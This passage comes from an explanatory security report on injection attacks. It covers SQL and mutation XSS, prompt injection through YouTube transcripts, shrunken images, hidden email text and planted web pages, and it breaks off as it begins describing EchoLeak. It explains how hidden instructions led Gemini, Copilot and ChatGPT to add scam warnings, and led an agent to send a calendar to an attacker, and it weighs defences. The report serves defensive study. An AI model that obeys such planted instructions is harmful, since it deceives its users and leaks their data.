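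Su and Wassermann describe a version that involves a second victim. In an application that stores search conditions under labels, an attacker saves a condition that also deletes a table, under an innocent label. Another user then selects and runs it. In both cases, the application treats an outsider's input as its own data once it has been stored. Under Ray and Ligatti's definition, this still counts as an attack if the application treats the database as an untrusted source, or if the database records which characters came from outside.

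Mutation cross-site scripting is harder to foresee, because the browser itself turns harmless code into harmful code. It mainly affects sites that let strangers use some formatting. A webmail service, for example, has to display bold type and links in messages, so it cannot escape all the HTML, the code that describes web pages. Instead, it uses a sanitiser, a program that removes scripts and other dangerous parts of the HTML and keeps the rest.

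Heiderich and colleagues trace the first example to a non-security bug report from 2006 about a browser's print preview. A year later Hasegawa, whose analysis they cite, showed that the browser sometimes dropped the quotation marks around a setting when it converted part of a page back into text. A harmless description of a picture could then split in two, with the second half becoming a command to run a script. The sanitiser had correctly passed the original text, which contained nothing that a browser would run.

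Researchers found that nearly all webmail services, including Hotmail and Yahoo! Mail, were vulnerable to attacks of this kind. Opening a malicious message was often safe, but clicking "Reply" could trigger the attack because most services then copied the message into the editing window through a conversion that changed it.

Browser makers fixed many of the individual faults, but the sequence of steps that allows such attacks remained common. *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* (Braun, 2025) describes this sequence. A typical sanitiser parses untrusted HTML into a tree, removes the dangerous branches and turns the tree back into text. The website passes that text to the browser, which parses it again and inserts the result into the page. Turning HTML into text and parsing it again can change it, and its meaning also depends on the part of the page around it. The sanitiser parses the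 text as if it were in an empty page, while the browser parses it in its real position. The browser can therefore produce a different tree from the one the sanitiser checked.

Sanitisers also contain plain errors. *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024) tested 11 of them, written in five programming languages, on HTML that is difficult to parse. All 11 parsed some of it wrongly and removed harmless content, and the researchers' software bypassed nine. Some attacks used a sanitiser's errors to turn harmless code into harmful code. SonarSource's *mXSS Explained* describes another mistake, which it calls desanitization, in which a developer cleans the text correctly but then edits it before sending it to the browser. Even a small edit can change how the browser parses the rest.

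In each of these failures, a check establishes that some text *x* is safe, a later step *T* changes the text, and the interpreter acts on *T*(*x*). The result of the check holds for *T*(*x*) only if *T* cannot turn safe text into unsafe text, and nobody had established that in any of these cases. The check should therefore run after the last change, on the form that the interpreter will use, with the same grammar and in the same context. This rule also applies to input other than text. For example, a filter that inspects a full-size image has not checked the smaller copy that a model receives.

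Some browsers now offer a function, `setHTML`, that follows this rule. The developer specifies where in the page the content will go. The browser parses the untrusted HTML once, for that place, removes the dangerous branches and inserts the same tree. Braun explains that the function deliberately returns nothing, so developers can't reuse the cleaned text elsewhere. According to Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026), Firefox 148 was the first browser to include the standard version. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* lists support in Chrome and Edge from version 146, but none in Safari.

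WHATWG's *Dynamic markup insertion*, part of the HTML standard, requires developers who turn a sanitised tree back into text to treat that text as untrusted and sanitise it again. In this report's terms, the sanitiser's endorsement applies only to one tree in one place and lapses when the form changes. WHATWG also warns that `setHTML` cannot prevent every attack. Some websites use libraries that search a finished page for ordinary-looking content and run it as code, which is another transformation after the check.

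Checking input just before use, when its context is clear, has the drawback that the program often no longer has a record of who sent it. The sender can be identified when the text enters the system, but where it will end up is not yet known. Both SqlCheck and Ray and Ligatti's definition address this by marking input when it arrives and reading the marks just before use. This technique is called taint tracking, and engineers are now adapting it to AI agents.

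### Why prompts have no placeholders

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection because the database fixes the structure of the command before the input arrives and never parses the input as SQL. A language model has no such stage. Developers can put the instructions first in a prompt and a stranger's CV after them, but each token the model produces can depend on every word of both, so text in the CV can still act as an instruction.

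David C therefore considers it dangerous to treat the two flaws as alike, because engineers who know SQL injection may expect a similar fix, and he thinks there may never be one.

The formal definitions rely on properties that ordinary language lacks. Su and Wassermann's definition requires a grammar in which the CV fills one permitted node. A developer can put tags around the CV, and David C agrees that this makes attacks harder, but the tags don't guarantee that the assistant will treat the CV only as data. Ray and Ligatti's definition requires values that do nothing by themselves. They concede that their approach is at a disadvantage where such values are hard to define, and ordinary language is an extreme case. "The meeting has moved to Friday" is a statement of fact, but an assistant that reads it may properly change a calendar.

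For the same reason, checking the final form is less effective with a model than with a browser. A filter can read the exact text that the model will receive, but it has no grammar to test that text against. It can look for suspicious phrases, but David C points out that an attacker has endless ways to reword a command. The filter therefore has the same weakness as Coca-Cola's list of forbidden names.

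The older repairs still work in the ordinary software around a model. If an agent looks up customers' orders, its harness can use a parameterised query and treat whatever the model supplies as a value. A sentence planted in an email then cannot run as SQL, even if the model copies it word for word. It can still cause the model to supply another customer's number, which is a valid value, so the harness must also check whose orders the user may see.

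## Automatic captions, transcripts and resized images

Speech recognition software can put obscene words into a transcript even when no attacker is involved. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, found such errors on popular children's channels, including Sesame Street and Ryan's World. Captions turned "crab" into "crap" and "buster" into "bastard".

The sample was just over 7,000 English-language videos from 24 channels. The researchers searched two transcripts of each video for taboo words, one from YouTube's automatic captions and one from Amazon Transcribe, a commercial service. Their word list combined a public collection of more than 1,300 offensive terms with 76 taboo words that a field study had recorded from children aged one to ten. To exclude harmless words, they deleted any, such as "stupid" and "pig", that occurred at least five times in the subtitles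 of 57 Disney and Pixar films rated for all ages. They also removed words for nationalities and religions, leaving 1,301 words.

About 40 percent of YouTube's transcripts and 52 percent of Amazon's contained at least one of these words. Those figures overstate the errors because speakers sometimes did say the word. "Ho", for instance, was listed as an insult but is also part of Santa Claus's laugh. The researchers therefore chose 16 words that clearly did not belong in a children's video, and found at least one of them in nearly a tenth of the videos. The counts for the separate channels add up to 813 for Amazon and 57 for YouTube, so most of these words were in the Amazon transcripts, which the researchers had ordered themselves and no child had seen.

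Two people listened to 100 randomly chosen passages in which a transcript contained one of five especially bad words, and confirmed that none of the words was in the audio. Amazon Transcribe gave many of the taboo words high confidence scores, so a filter that removed low-scoring words would have missed them. The errors tended to occur with music, songs, baby talk, children's voices and people speaking English as a second language. Some videos with no speech also got captions.

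The researchers tried to repair the captions with language models that fill in blanks. Given "I love to eat crap and lobster for dinner", their program removes "crap", lists words with a similar spelling or sound, and picks the one that the model rates most likely to fit the gap, which should be "crab". They tested five models on errors that a single word could fix. The best one restored the right word in 28 percent of the YouTube cases and 25 percent of the Amazon cases, and in about one case in six its first choice was another taboo word. Another model rated "porn" more likely than "corn" to complete "I love". The researchers thought a person could choose from the best model's top five guesses, which included the right word about 40 percent of the time. They also suggested using the video's images, since a video about a crab will often show one.

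YouTube Kids, the separate app for children, does not show automatic captions. Slashdot's *YouTube's Captions Insert Explicit Language In Kids' Videos* quotes a Wired report in which a YouTube spokesperson recommended that app for children under 13. But many families use ordinary YouTube, where captions are available on the same videos. Google warns uploaders that automatic captions may misrepresent what people say, and tells them to always review the captions and correct any mistakes.

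The person left to check automatic captions may also be the one viewers blame for errors. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) tested subtitles containing real Google Meet errors and found that the errors lowered viewers' opinions of the speaker and the content. Errors can also mislead software. Ramesh and colleagues point out that some filters for unsuitable children's videos use automatic transcripts, so a filter could reject a harmless video because of a word the recogniser invented.

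Unlike Coca-Cola's bot, which had published strangers' words under the company's name, the captions attributed the software's own mistakes to innocent speakers. A more accurate speech recogniser would have prevented the harm.

### Recognition errors since 2022

Speech recognisers still produce words that nobody said. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, remains by far the most downloaded of the openly available ones. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested one of Whisper's larger versions on 600 clips of music and 42 of near silence. It produced words for 97 percent of the music clips and 62 percent of the near-silent ones, so a children's video with music and no speech could easily still get false captions.

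Training a speech recogniser to output nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. One Whisper variant, whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training, produced text for only 17 percent of the silent clips. But it recovered just 41 percent of spoken phrases, compared with 70 percent for the original. Zolkepli got better results by also training the model on synthetic speech containing the phrases it tends to hallucinate. The best version produced text for 2 percent of the silent clips and recovered 83 percent of the spoken phrases.

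Speech recognisers also insert invented words into transcripts of ordinary speech. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recognisers on recordings of companies' earnings calls, and annotators marked words that matched nothing in the sound. Such words appeared in the transcripts of 21 to 44 percent of the clips, depending on the recogniser. The study selected clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so the rates in normal use should be much lower. Most of the inventions were stock phrases such as "thank you", but a language model graded more than a quarter as seriously distorting the meaning, even for the recognisers that mainly produced minor ones. The best detector tested on Whisper found 59 percent of the affected clips, and nearly half of its alarms were false.

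Children's speech remains harder to transcribe than adults'. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. *KIRA* (2026) tested seven recognisers on MyST, a public collection of children's speech, and measured rates from 14 percent to 38 percent, with Whisper's the highest. Further training on children's speech reduced the best rate to 9 percent. *ChildVox* (2026) reports 15 percent for a large Whisper model on MyST, but 40 percent on a second set of children's recordings. The two MyST results for Whisper differ so much that the model version or the test procedure must have a large effect.

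These studies cover models that anyone can download, not YouTube's current captions, and none counts obscene words. They show that the causes Ramesh and colleagues identified are still present, but the 40 percent and 1 percent figures for YouTube apply to 2022.

### Instructions in a transcript

More accurate speech recognition does not protect a model from a hostile speaker. A model can summarise a video from text alone. Software converts the speech to text, a tool fetches the text, and the harness adds it to the prompt with the user's request. If the speaker gives a command, an accurate transcript delivers it to the model.

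Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the danger in May 2023, when ChatGPT could fetch outside material through add-ons called plugins. Willison (2023) identifies the plugin in the demonstration as VoxScript. Rehberger's account, *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* (Embrace The Red), describes a video whose transcript ended with instructions to print a set phrase and then tell jokes as a genie. ChatGPT read the transcript and did both. Rehberger warned that the same method could be used for scams and data theft.

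According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, Rehberger had added those instructions by editing the transcript, so a person watching the video would not have heard them. Uploaders need to edit captions to correct errors such as "crap" for "crab", but the same permission lets them add any other text, and the plugin passed on the edited text unchanged. An attacker could also speak the command and let the recogniser transcribe it, though viewers would then have a chance to notice.

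A meeting summariser is meant to list some instructions as tasks, such as a manager's request that Dana send the budget by Friday. *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* (Evron and Schneier, 2025) argues that participants can exploit this without giving the software direct commands. A speaker who wants to play down an overspend can talk early, repeat the point, and use phrases such as "key takeaway" that match the summary's headings. The summary, which colleagues treat as an impartial record, can then favour one participant even if the transcript is accurate. Evron and Schneier expect this to happen but do not report a case. They suggest that summarisers could record who said what and weigh a statement partly by the speaker's role.

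In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing a program that writes reports from body-camera recordings when one report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. Sergeant Keel told FOX 13, in *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, that the software had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. The AI Incident Database has a second-hand version in which the department is West Jordan's and the film is a Harry Potter one, so the details are uncertain. In either version, the program lost track of who was speaking and turned a film's dialogue into a statement of fact in a police report, without anyone trying to deceive it. This error was easy to spot, but a threat or a confession from a television drama might have looked plausible.

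Some newer models take in sound directly, without a separate transcript. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a way to alter recordings so that these models follow hidden instructions while people hear something like a natural echo. In tests on 13 models, using requests the attacker had not seen in advance, average success rates ranged from 79 to 96 percent depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure also carried out unauthorised actions, including downloading files and emailing out a user's information. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the model or a closely related one, which is often available because many developers publish their models.

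Chen and colleagues list recorded conversations and online meetings among the likely targets. In Rehberger's demonstration, a suspicious user could have opened the transcript and found the added lines. But an altered recording that goes straight into an audio model may leave no transcript to check, and listening to it again does not help if the change sounds like an echo.

However, changing the form of untrusted input can make planted commands less effective. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports an experiment that converted untrusted text into synthetic speech before giving it to two audio models, but kept the trusted instructions as text. The success rate of planted commands fell from 27 to 1 percent for one model and from 51 to 16 percent for the other. Perhaps the difference in form helped the models distinguish the untrusted content from the trusted instructions. If so, a service that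 transcribes speech before passing it to a model loses that advantage, because the untrusted words and the user's request both reach the model as text. The experiment used plainly spoken commands, though, and did not test recordings like those of Chen and colleagues.

### Text that appears when a picture shrinks

Many AI services shrink large pictures before passing them to a model. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, showed that a picture can look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions once the service has shrunk it. The dangerous content appears only after the conversion, as in the web attacks that changed code after a check.

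Suppose a service reduces a picture of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels to 500 by 500. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour, divides the original into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and keeps one pixel from each. The result therefore depends on only 250,000 of the original 4 million pixels.

An attacker who knows which pixels the service will keep can hide a second picture in them. If the kept pixel in a block is white and the other 15 are black, the pixels blend together at full size and the block looks dark, but in the small version it becomes a single white pixel. Across the whole picture, such pixels can form letters.

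Other methods use more of the original. For a reduction of this size, each new pixel *y* can be a weighted sum of 16 old ones:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*x*₁₆

Nearest-neighbour gives one pixel a weight of 1 and the rest 0. A plain average gives each pixel a weight of 1/16, so the new pixel would be dark, much as the block looks to a person. Bicubic interpolation, a common method that produces smoother pictures, also uses 16 pixels but gives some much more weight than others, so an attacker can concentrate on the influential ones. In Trail of Bits' example for this method, dark areas of the original turn red in the smaller version, and black text stands out against them.

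Engineers call the underlying effect aliasing. When samples are too far apart to capture a fine pattern, they can produce a different one, such as the false ripples on a striped shirt on television. Those ripples are accidental, whereas an attacker chooses the pixels so that the false pattern is a message. The resizing software does its arithmetic correctly in both cases, but the result is unfaithful because a shrunken picture is supposed to look like the original.

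SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* notes that researchers had earlier used image-scaling attacks against image-recognition systems that required pictures of a fixed size. Trail of Bits applied the idea to models that can read instructions and use tools. The attack worked against the command-line tool, web interface and programming interface for Google's Gemini, as well as Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Because products shrink pictures in different ways, the researchers first had to work out which method each one used.

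In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the Gemini command-line tool a picture that looked harmless. Shrinking the picture revealed hidden text that made the model use Zapier, a service that connects applications, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The attack also required a setting that let Zapier's tools run without asking the user. Trail of Bits describes this setting as part of the default configuration for connecting Zapier, so a user could have had it on without choosing it.

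Trail of Bits does not report how Google or Genspark responded. It recommends that services limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking pictures. If a service must transform a picture, Trail of Bits says it should show the user the version that the model will receive, even in command-line tools. It doubts that switching to a less vulnerable resizing method would reliably fix the problem, because attacks are not limited to the three methods it studied.

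### Checking what the machine receives

The children's captions, Rehberger's transcript and the shrunken pictures differ in what a person could have checked:

| Case | What a person perceives | What a machine receives | What a person could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's captions | A presenter says "crab" and the caption reads "crap" | "Crap", if a filter reads the captions | Both the sound and the caption |
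| Rehberger's transcript | An ordinary talk | The talk, with a command at the end | The video, and the transcript if the user opened it |
| Shrunken picture | A harmless picture | A smaller picture with readable instructions | Only the full-size picture, unless the service shows the smaller one |

Viewers who can hear have a fair chance of noticing a bad caption because they can check it against the soundtrack, which deaf viewers who rely on the caption cannot do. With resized images, even careful users may miss a problem because the interface shows them the wrong version. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image while the model received the smaller one.

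A preview would correct that only if someone looks at it and can see the text. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by the browser maker Brave, describes a different weakness in Comet, a competing browser with an AI assistant. The instructions were written in faint blue letters on a yellow background. When a user took a screenshot and asked about it, the assistant read the letters and treated them as commands. Showing the user that screenshot would not have helped much, because the user had already failed to read the text in it. A preview also helps little when an agent collects pictures by itself while its user is doing something else.

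Trail of Bits therefore considers limits on what the model can do a stronger defence than previews. Text in a picture should not be able to start a sensitive action unless the user explicitly confirms it. This can protect users who never find the hidden text, because someone who asked for a description of a picture can still refuse a request to email a calendar to a stranger.

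## AI summaries of email and web pages

A summariser that cannot take actions can still cause harm, because its reader may act on the summary. Trail of Bits favours asking users to confirm sensitive actions, but this defence does not protect someone who reads a false warning in a summary and calls the number in it.

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack of this kind on Gemini for Workspace, the AI assistant in Gmail and Google's office software. A researcher had submitted the attack to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI.

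### A false warning from Gemini

The attacker writes an ordinary email and adds a passage that the recipient cannot see, using white text on a white background or a font size of zero. The email needs no links or attachments, so a spam filter has little to flag. The recipient opens it, sees only the ordinary message and clicks "Summarize this email".

Gemini receives the email's HTML, including a passage that the attacker has made invisible to the recipient. In it, the attacker addresses Gemini, imitates an administrator's instruction and asks for a particular warning at the end of the summary. Gemini summarises the visible message and then adds the warning, which tells the recipient that their Gmail password has been compromised and that they should call a phone number, which a scammer answers.

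The warning appears in Google's own window, without a caption like Coca-Cola's, and the reader can't tell from the visible email where it came from. A faithful summary would have left out the invisible passage or reported that the sender had hidden an instruction in the message.

0DIN showed that the attack worked but did not publish a success rate. It rated the risk as moderate because an attacker could send such emails in bulk but still needed recipients to use the summary feature. This was becoming less of an obstacle, as Gmail's mobile app already produced summaries automatically, according to TechSpot. 0DIN's demonstration, however, used the summary button.

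Figueroa says the attack succeeded partly because the passage imitated an administrator, which supposedly gave it higher priority. This fits Ye and colleagues' findings about wording, but 0DIN did not report a trial without the imitation, so it is unclear how much the imitation contributed.

*Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini’s Email Summaries* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that neither Google nor 0DIN had seen any sign of real attacks. Daily Security Review's *Google Gemini Email Summary Flaw Enables Hidden Phishing Attacks* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the company was "constantly hardening our already robust defenses" and that more protections were on the way. According to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), Google had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links. Blocking links would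 not have stopped 0DIN's example, which used a phone number. Figueroa suggests flagging any summary that contains a phone number or urgent security language, but many genuine emails, such as those from clinics and plumbers, also contain phone numbers.

Google now tells Workspace users that Gemini may warn them about malicious content, leave it out of the answer, or decline to answer at all. In Google's example, a user asks for a summary of several emails and gets no summary because one of them is malicious. Someone who sends a malicious email might therefore still be able to prevent a summary, even if they can no longer plant a fake warning in it.

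### Copilot, ChatGPT and real phishing emails

Six months after 0DIN's report, researchers at the security company Permiso got much the same result from Microsoft Copilot. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three places where a user can ask Copilot to summarize an email: a button in Outlook, a chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program.

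When the email was short and the planted instruction obvious, Copilot detected it and refused to summarise. When the instruction was surrounded by more ordinary business text, results varied. The Outlook button sometimes produced a normal summary and sometimes included fragments of the planted text. The chat pane usually ignored the instruction but complied in some email programs. Teams was the most compliant, producing a normal summary followed by the attacker's text. Permiso gives no counts, so this ranking is rough. Users have no reason to expect three features with the same name to behave differently.

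The planted text could be a security alert with a link. In some tests, Copilot also put recent Teams messages into that link. The EchoLeak flaw had already allowed this kind of data theft in 2025. Microsoft reproduced the problem within five days of Permiso's report in January 2026 and finished distributing a fix on 11 March.

An attacker can also put the instruction on a web page. Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published in May 2026, describes an attack on users who open a page in Firefox and ask ChatGPT to summarise it. Permiso tested a software project's description on GitHub and a page of its own about Kosovo. ChatGPT summarised each page and then added the attacker's text. For the GitHub page, this was a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a working link and no indication that the link came from the page. In another version, the link was a QR code, which the user opens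 on a phone, avoiding the desktop browser's checks on suspicious addresses.

OpenAI first told Permiso it could not reproduce the problem. After a fuller report, it classified the submission as not applicable, and later as a duplicate of an issue someone else had reported. Permiso's timeline does not list a fix.

Hidden text can also replace the facts in a message. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, describes a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint. Gibney built a simple summariser for Outlook around Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and deliberately left out the usual protections. Two versions of an email about an invoice looked almost identical on screen, but one contained 472 invisible characters in addition to the 537 visible ones. Gibney chose the criteria for success in advance and ran each version ten times:

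| What the summary contained | Ordinary email | Email with hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| The false amount, €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The false date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The name of the person in the visible email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The real deadline | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one, and no summary mentioned a contradiction. Gibney set the model's randomness to zero, which makes repeated runs nearly identical, so the ten runs are weaker evidence than they look. Gibney also acknowledges that the test covers one message and one model in the most vulnerable arrangement.

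An attacker who writes the whole email benefits from hiding the false amount mainly when someone or something else checks the visible text, such as a careful colleague or a mail filter, or when the attacker wants the message to look innocent afterwards. Otherwise, the attacker could state the amount openly.

By October 2026 attackers were using hidden instructions in real phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. The sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge senders by reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and a hidden instruction for the reader's AI assistant. If the reader overlooked the email, the assistant might draw attention back to it by describing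 it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no victim whose assistant followed the instruction. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the assistant to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details.

### Accurate summaries of planted claims

A model that ignored every instruction in its source material would resist all these attacks, but it could still pass on a falsehood because it is meant to report the source's claims.

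Burger King exploited this in April 2017, before chatbots were common. A 15-second television advertisement ended with an actor in the chain's uniform saying "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The words "OK Google" activated viewers' Google Home speakers, which answer spoken questions, and the speakers read out the opening line of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper. A week earlier someone, apparently from Burger King, had rewritten that line as an appetising list of ingredients.

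The actor's command to other people's devices was an ordinary question, and Google Home read the line correctly. The problem was that anyone could edit the line. Journalists who changed it heard Google Home read out their version within minutes, and vandals soon edited it too.

Google quickly stopped its speakers from responding to Burger King's advertisement, and Wikipedia's editors restored the old text and locked the article. These fixes covered only that advertisement and that article, so another company could still have tried a new phrase and a different article. *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home* (Roberts, 2017) found that American law apparently did nothing to prevent this. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told Roberts that it had asked the Federal Trade Commission to examine such always-listening devices, and that the agency had declined to investigate.

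In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and put himself first, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The article took 20 minutes to write, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews, the AI answers above Google's search results, were repeating his claim as fact, though Anthropic's Claude did not.

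Germain had chosen an easy target. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so a single page could dominate the subject. The same method might well fail for a question that thousands of pages already answer, but people often ask about obscure things, such as a local firm or a new product. Germain also found companies influencing AI answers about health and personal finance. In one case, the information about a medical product came from a fake study a company put online.

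Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Later, during the recording of the Scientific American interview, the interviewer searched for the best traffic police at hula-hooping, the subject of another of Germain's invented articles, and Google's AI Overview still named officers who do not exist.

On 15 May 2026, Google changed its spam policies to state that they cover AI answers in Search, according to PPC Land (2026). Under the current policies, attempts to manipulate those answers are spam, and offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google describes the change as a clarification of rules it already enforced. The policy gives Google grounds to act against a page like Germain's, but only after a person or program has recognised the page as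 false.

In the email attacks, the model follows the attacker's instructions. When an attacker plants claims in the text, the model does what its user asked but repeats those claims. The two kinds of attack can be hard to separate, because an instruction may itself contain a claim. Gibney's hidden text, for example, combined false facts with a request not to mention their source.

### Which defences work against which attack

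Removing invisible text would stop the hidden instructions in 0DIN's and Gibney's tests but would not affect Germain's article, which was visible to everyone. Gibney recommends giving the model only the text that the recipient sees, but that can be hard to determine. Barracuda lists four common ways to hide an instruction, including HTML comments and zero-width characters. The faint letters in Brave's screenshot were on the screen, but hardly anyone could have read them.

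Some invisible text is legitimate. Google's spam policy forbids white text on a white background but allows text accessible only to screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. A filter that deleted all invisible text would delete the screen-reader text too. It would also miss a visible instruction at the end of a long email, and people who ask for a summary may never scroll that far.

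Separating the sender's content from the provider's own notices would make a false warning less convincing, even if the model still produced it. Figueroa proposes visually separating quoted material from AI-written text. For this to work, Google's real security alerts should never appear inside a summary, and each summary should carry a fixed label stating that all of its content comes from the sender's message. The harness would have to add that label, because a model that reproduces an attacker's warning could also reproduce an attacker's fake label.

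A label would not help with Gibney's invoice, because the reader would know that the amount came from the email and still have the wrong amount. A program could catch this error by comparing the summary with the visible message, which does not contain €46,200. The same check would not flag the answers about Germain, because they matched his article.

To check planted claims, the system needs evidence from another source. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a test by the security company Zscaler that supports this. Zscaler had found a live website that impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text telling AI agents to treat it as the authoritative site. Two of 26 models judged the fake site legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but none did when Zscaler supplied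 the real site for comparison. The test shows that a good reference helps, but Zscaler chose that reference, whereas a search engine has to find one itself among pages that may include more fakes.

Requiring two independent sources would probably have kept Germain's claim out of the answers on the first day, but it would also exclude many true statements, since a new restaurant's website may be the only source for its opening hours. Counting the pages that repeat a claim is not enough. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published an article that put her first in a later contest, but the AI tool she was trying to influence still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects that his claim had more support because other pages repeated it, including his own BBC article, which explained that it was false. If he is right, the tool counted an article correcting the claim as support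 for it. A check for independent sources therefore has to consider where a claim originated and whether the other pages endorse it.

A narrower rule would give less weight to what companies publish about themselves. Germain cites a study of requests for the best product or service of some kind. In about 44 percent of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first.

The information in an email usually can't be checked against an independent source. For example, the sender may be the only person who knows when a meeting is. Security warnings are an exception, because Google can check its own records for whether it has detected a problem with an account instead of relying on a summary.

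### Do readers check the sources?

When an AI summary names its source, readers can judge the claim for themselves. Many people would be suspicious of "According to Thomas Germain's website, the champion is Thomas Germain". Germain argues that ordinary search results allowed this judgement because readers went to the page and saw who had written it, whereas few people now click on the links beside an AI answer.

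*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) measured how references affect trust. In March and April 2024, the researchers showed 4,927 American adults answers by Google's AI to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group of 842 people saw the answers as ordinary search results and were told that AI had not written them. Another 814 saw the same text and were told that it came from AI. A third group of 785 were also told this, and the answers they saw included clickable references. Everyone rated each answer on seven-point scales for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The remaining participants saw other additions, such as coloured highlighting of uncertain statements, which reduced trust.

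References increased people's trust in the AI answers and their willingness to share them. To test whether the quality of the references mattered, Li and Aral randomly gave people either the original references or a version with one reference replaced by a broken, invalid or invented one. The replacement made no significant difference to trust. People with references clicked more and spent longer on the answers, so at least some of them looked. The references seem to have reassured readers whether or not they supported the text.

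The test of bad references was fairly mild. Li and Aral altered only one reference per answer, and in only seven of the nine answers, because the other two already had invented references. A reader who clicked a different link would have found nothing wrong. The experiment also included no planted claim from an obviously self-interested source, so it does not show whether readers would have noticed that Germain's claim came only from Germain.

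Permiso makes the stronger claim that readers trust a warning more in an assistant's summary than in the original email. *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) quotes an email in which Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher behind the Copilot report, said the most interesting finding was "how much more convincing the output became" inside the assistant's window. This is Ahmeti's impression, which Permiso did not test on users.

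The effect that Permiso describes remains unmeasured. Li and Aral found that people trusted identical text less on average when they believed AI had written it, but they compared AI answers with ordinary Google results, which people already tend to trust. The recipient of a phishing email is comparing an assistant from Google or Microsoft with a stranger. The difference Li and Aral found was also less robust than the effect of references, since its statistical significance changed in one of their checks. Researchers could test Permiso's claim by showing one group a false warning in an email and another group the same warning in a summary, and counting how many people in each group call the number.

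## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, let an attacker obtain some of a company's private data by sending an employee one email. Unlike a misleading summary, which does harm only if somebody reads it and acts on it, the attack did not require the employee to open the email or click on anything.

Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, discovered the flaw and built a working attack. Ravia (2025) gives the group's own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later wrote a case study, *EchoLeak*, from public information. The case study is a good guide to the attack's logic, but they did not reproduce the attack, so it adds no independent evidence that the attack worked.

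### How Copilot finds an answer

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs. Its language model, which Ravia identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4, was not trained on a customer's leave policy or last week's meeting notes. Copilot therefore uses retrieval-augmented generation to find the relevant text and add it to the prompt, which Microsoft calls "grounding" the answer.

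Before anyone asks a question, software of this kind usually divides each document into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers chosen so that passages about similar things have similar numbers. Microsoft's index for Copilot covers a user's mailbox as well as Word documents, presentations, PDF files and internal web pages.

When the user asks something, the software converts the question into a vector too and looks for the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness between a question *q* and a passage *d* is cosine similarity:

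cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom removes the effect of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. It depends only on the text, so a stranger's passage about parental leave can score as high as one from the personnel department. Microsoft also matches keywords and ranks results partly by whom the user works with, which may favour colleagues' documents but did not keep out Aim Labs' email.

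Copilot adds the selected passages to the prompt, the model writes an answer, and Copilot processes the answer before the office program displays it. If an employee asks about parental leave, the prompt might look like this:

```
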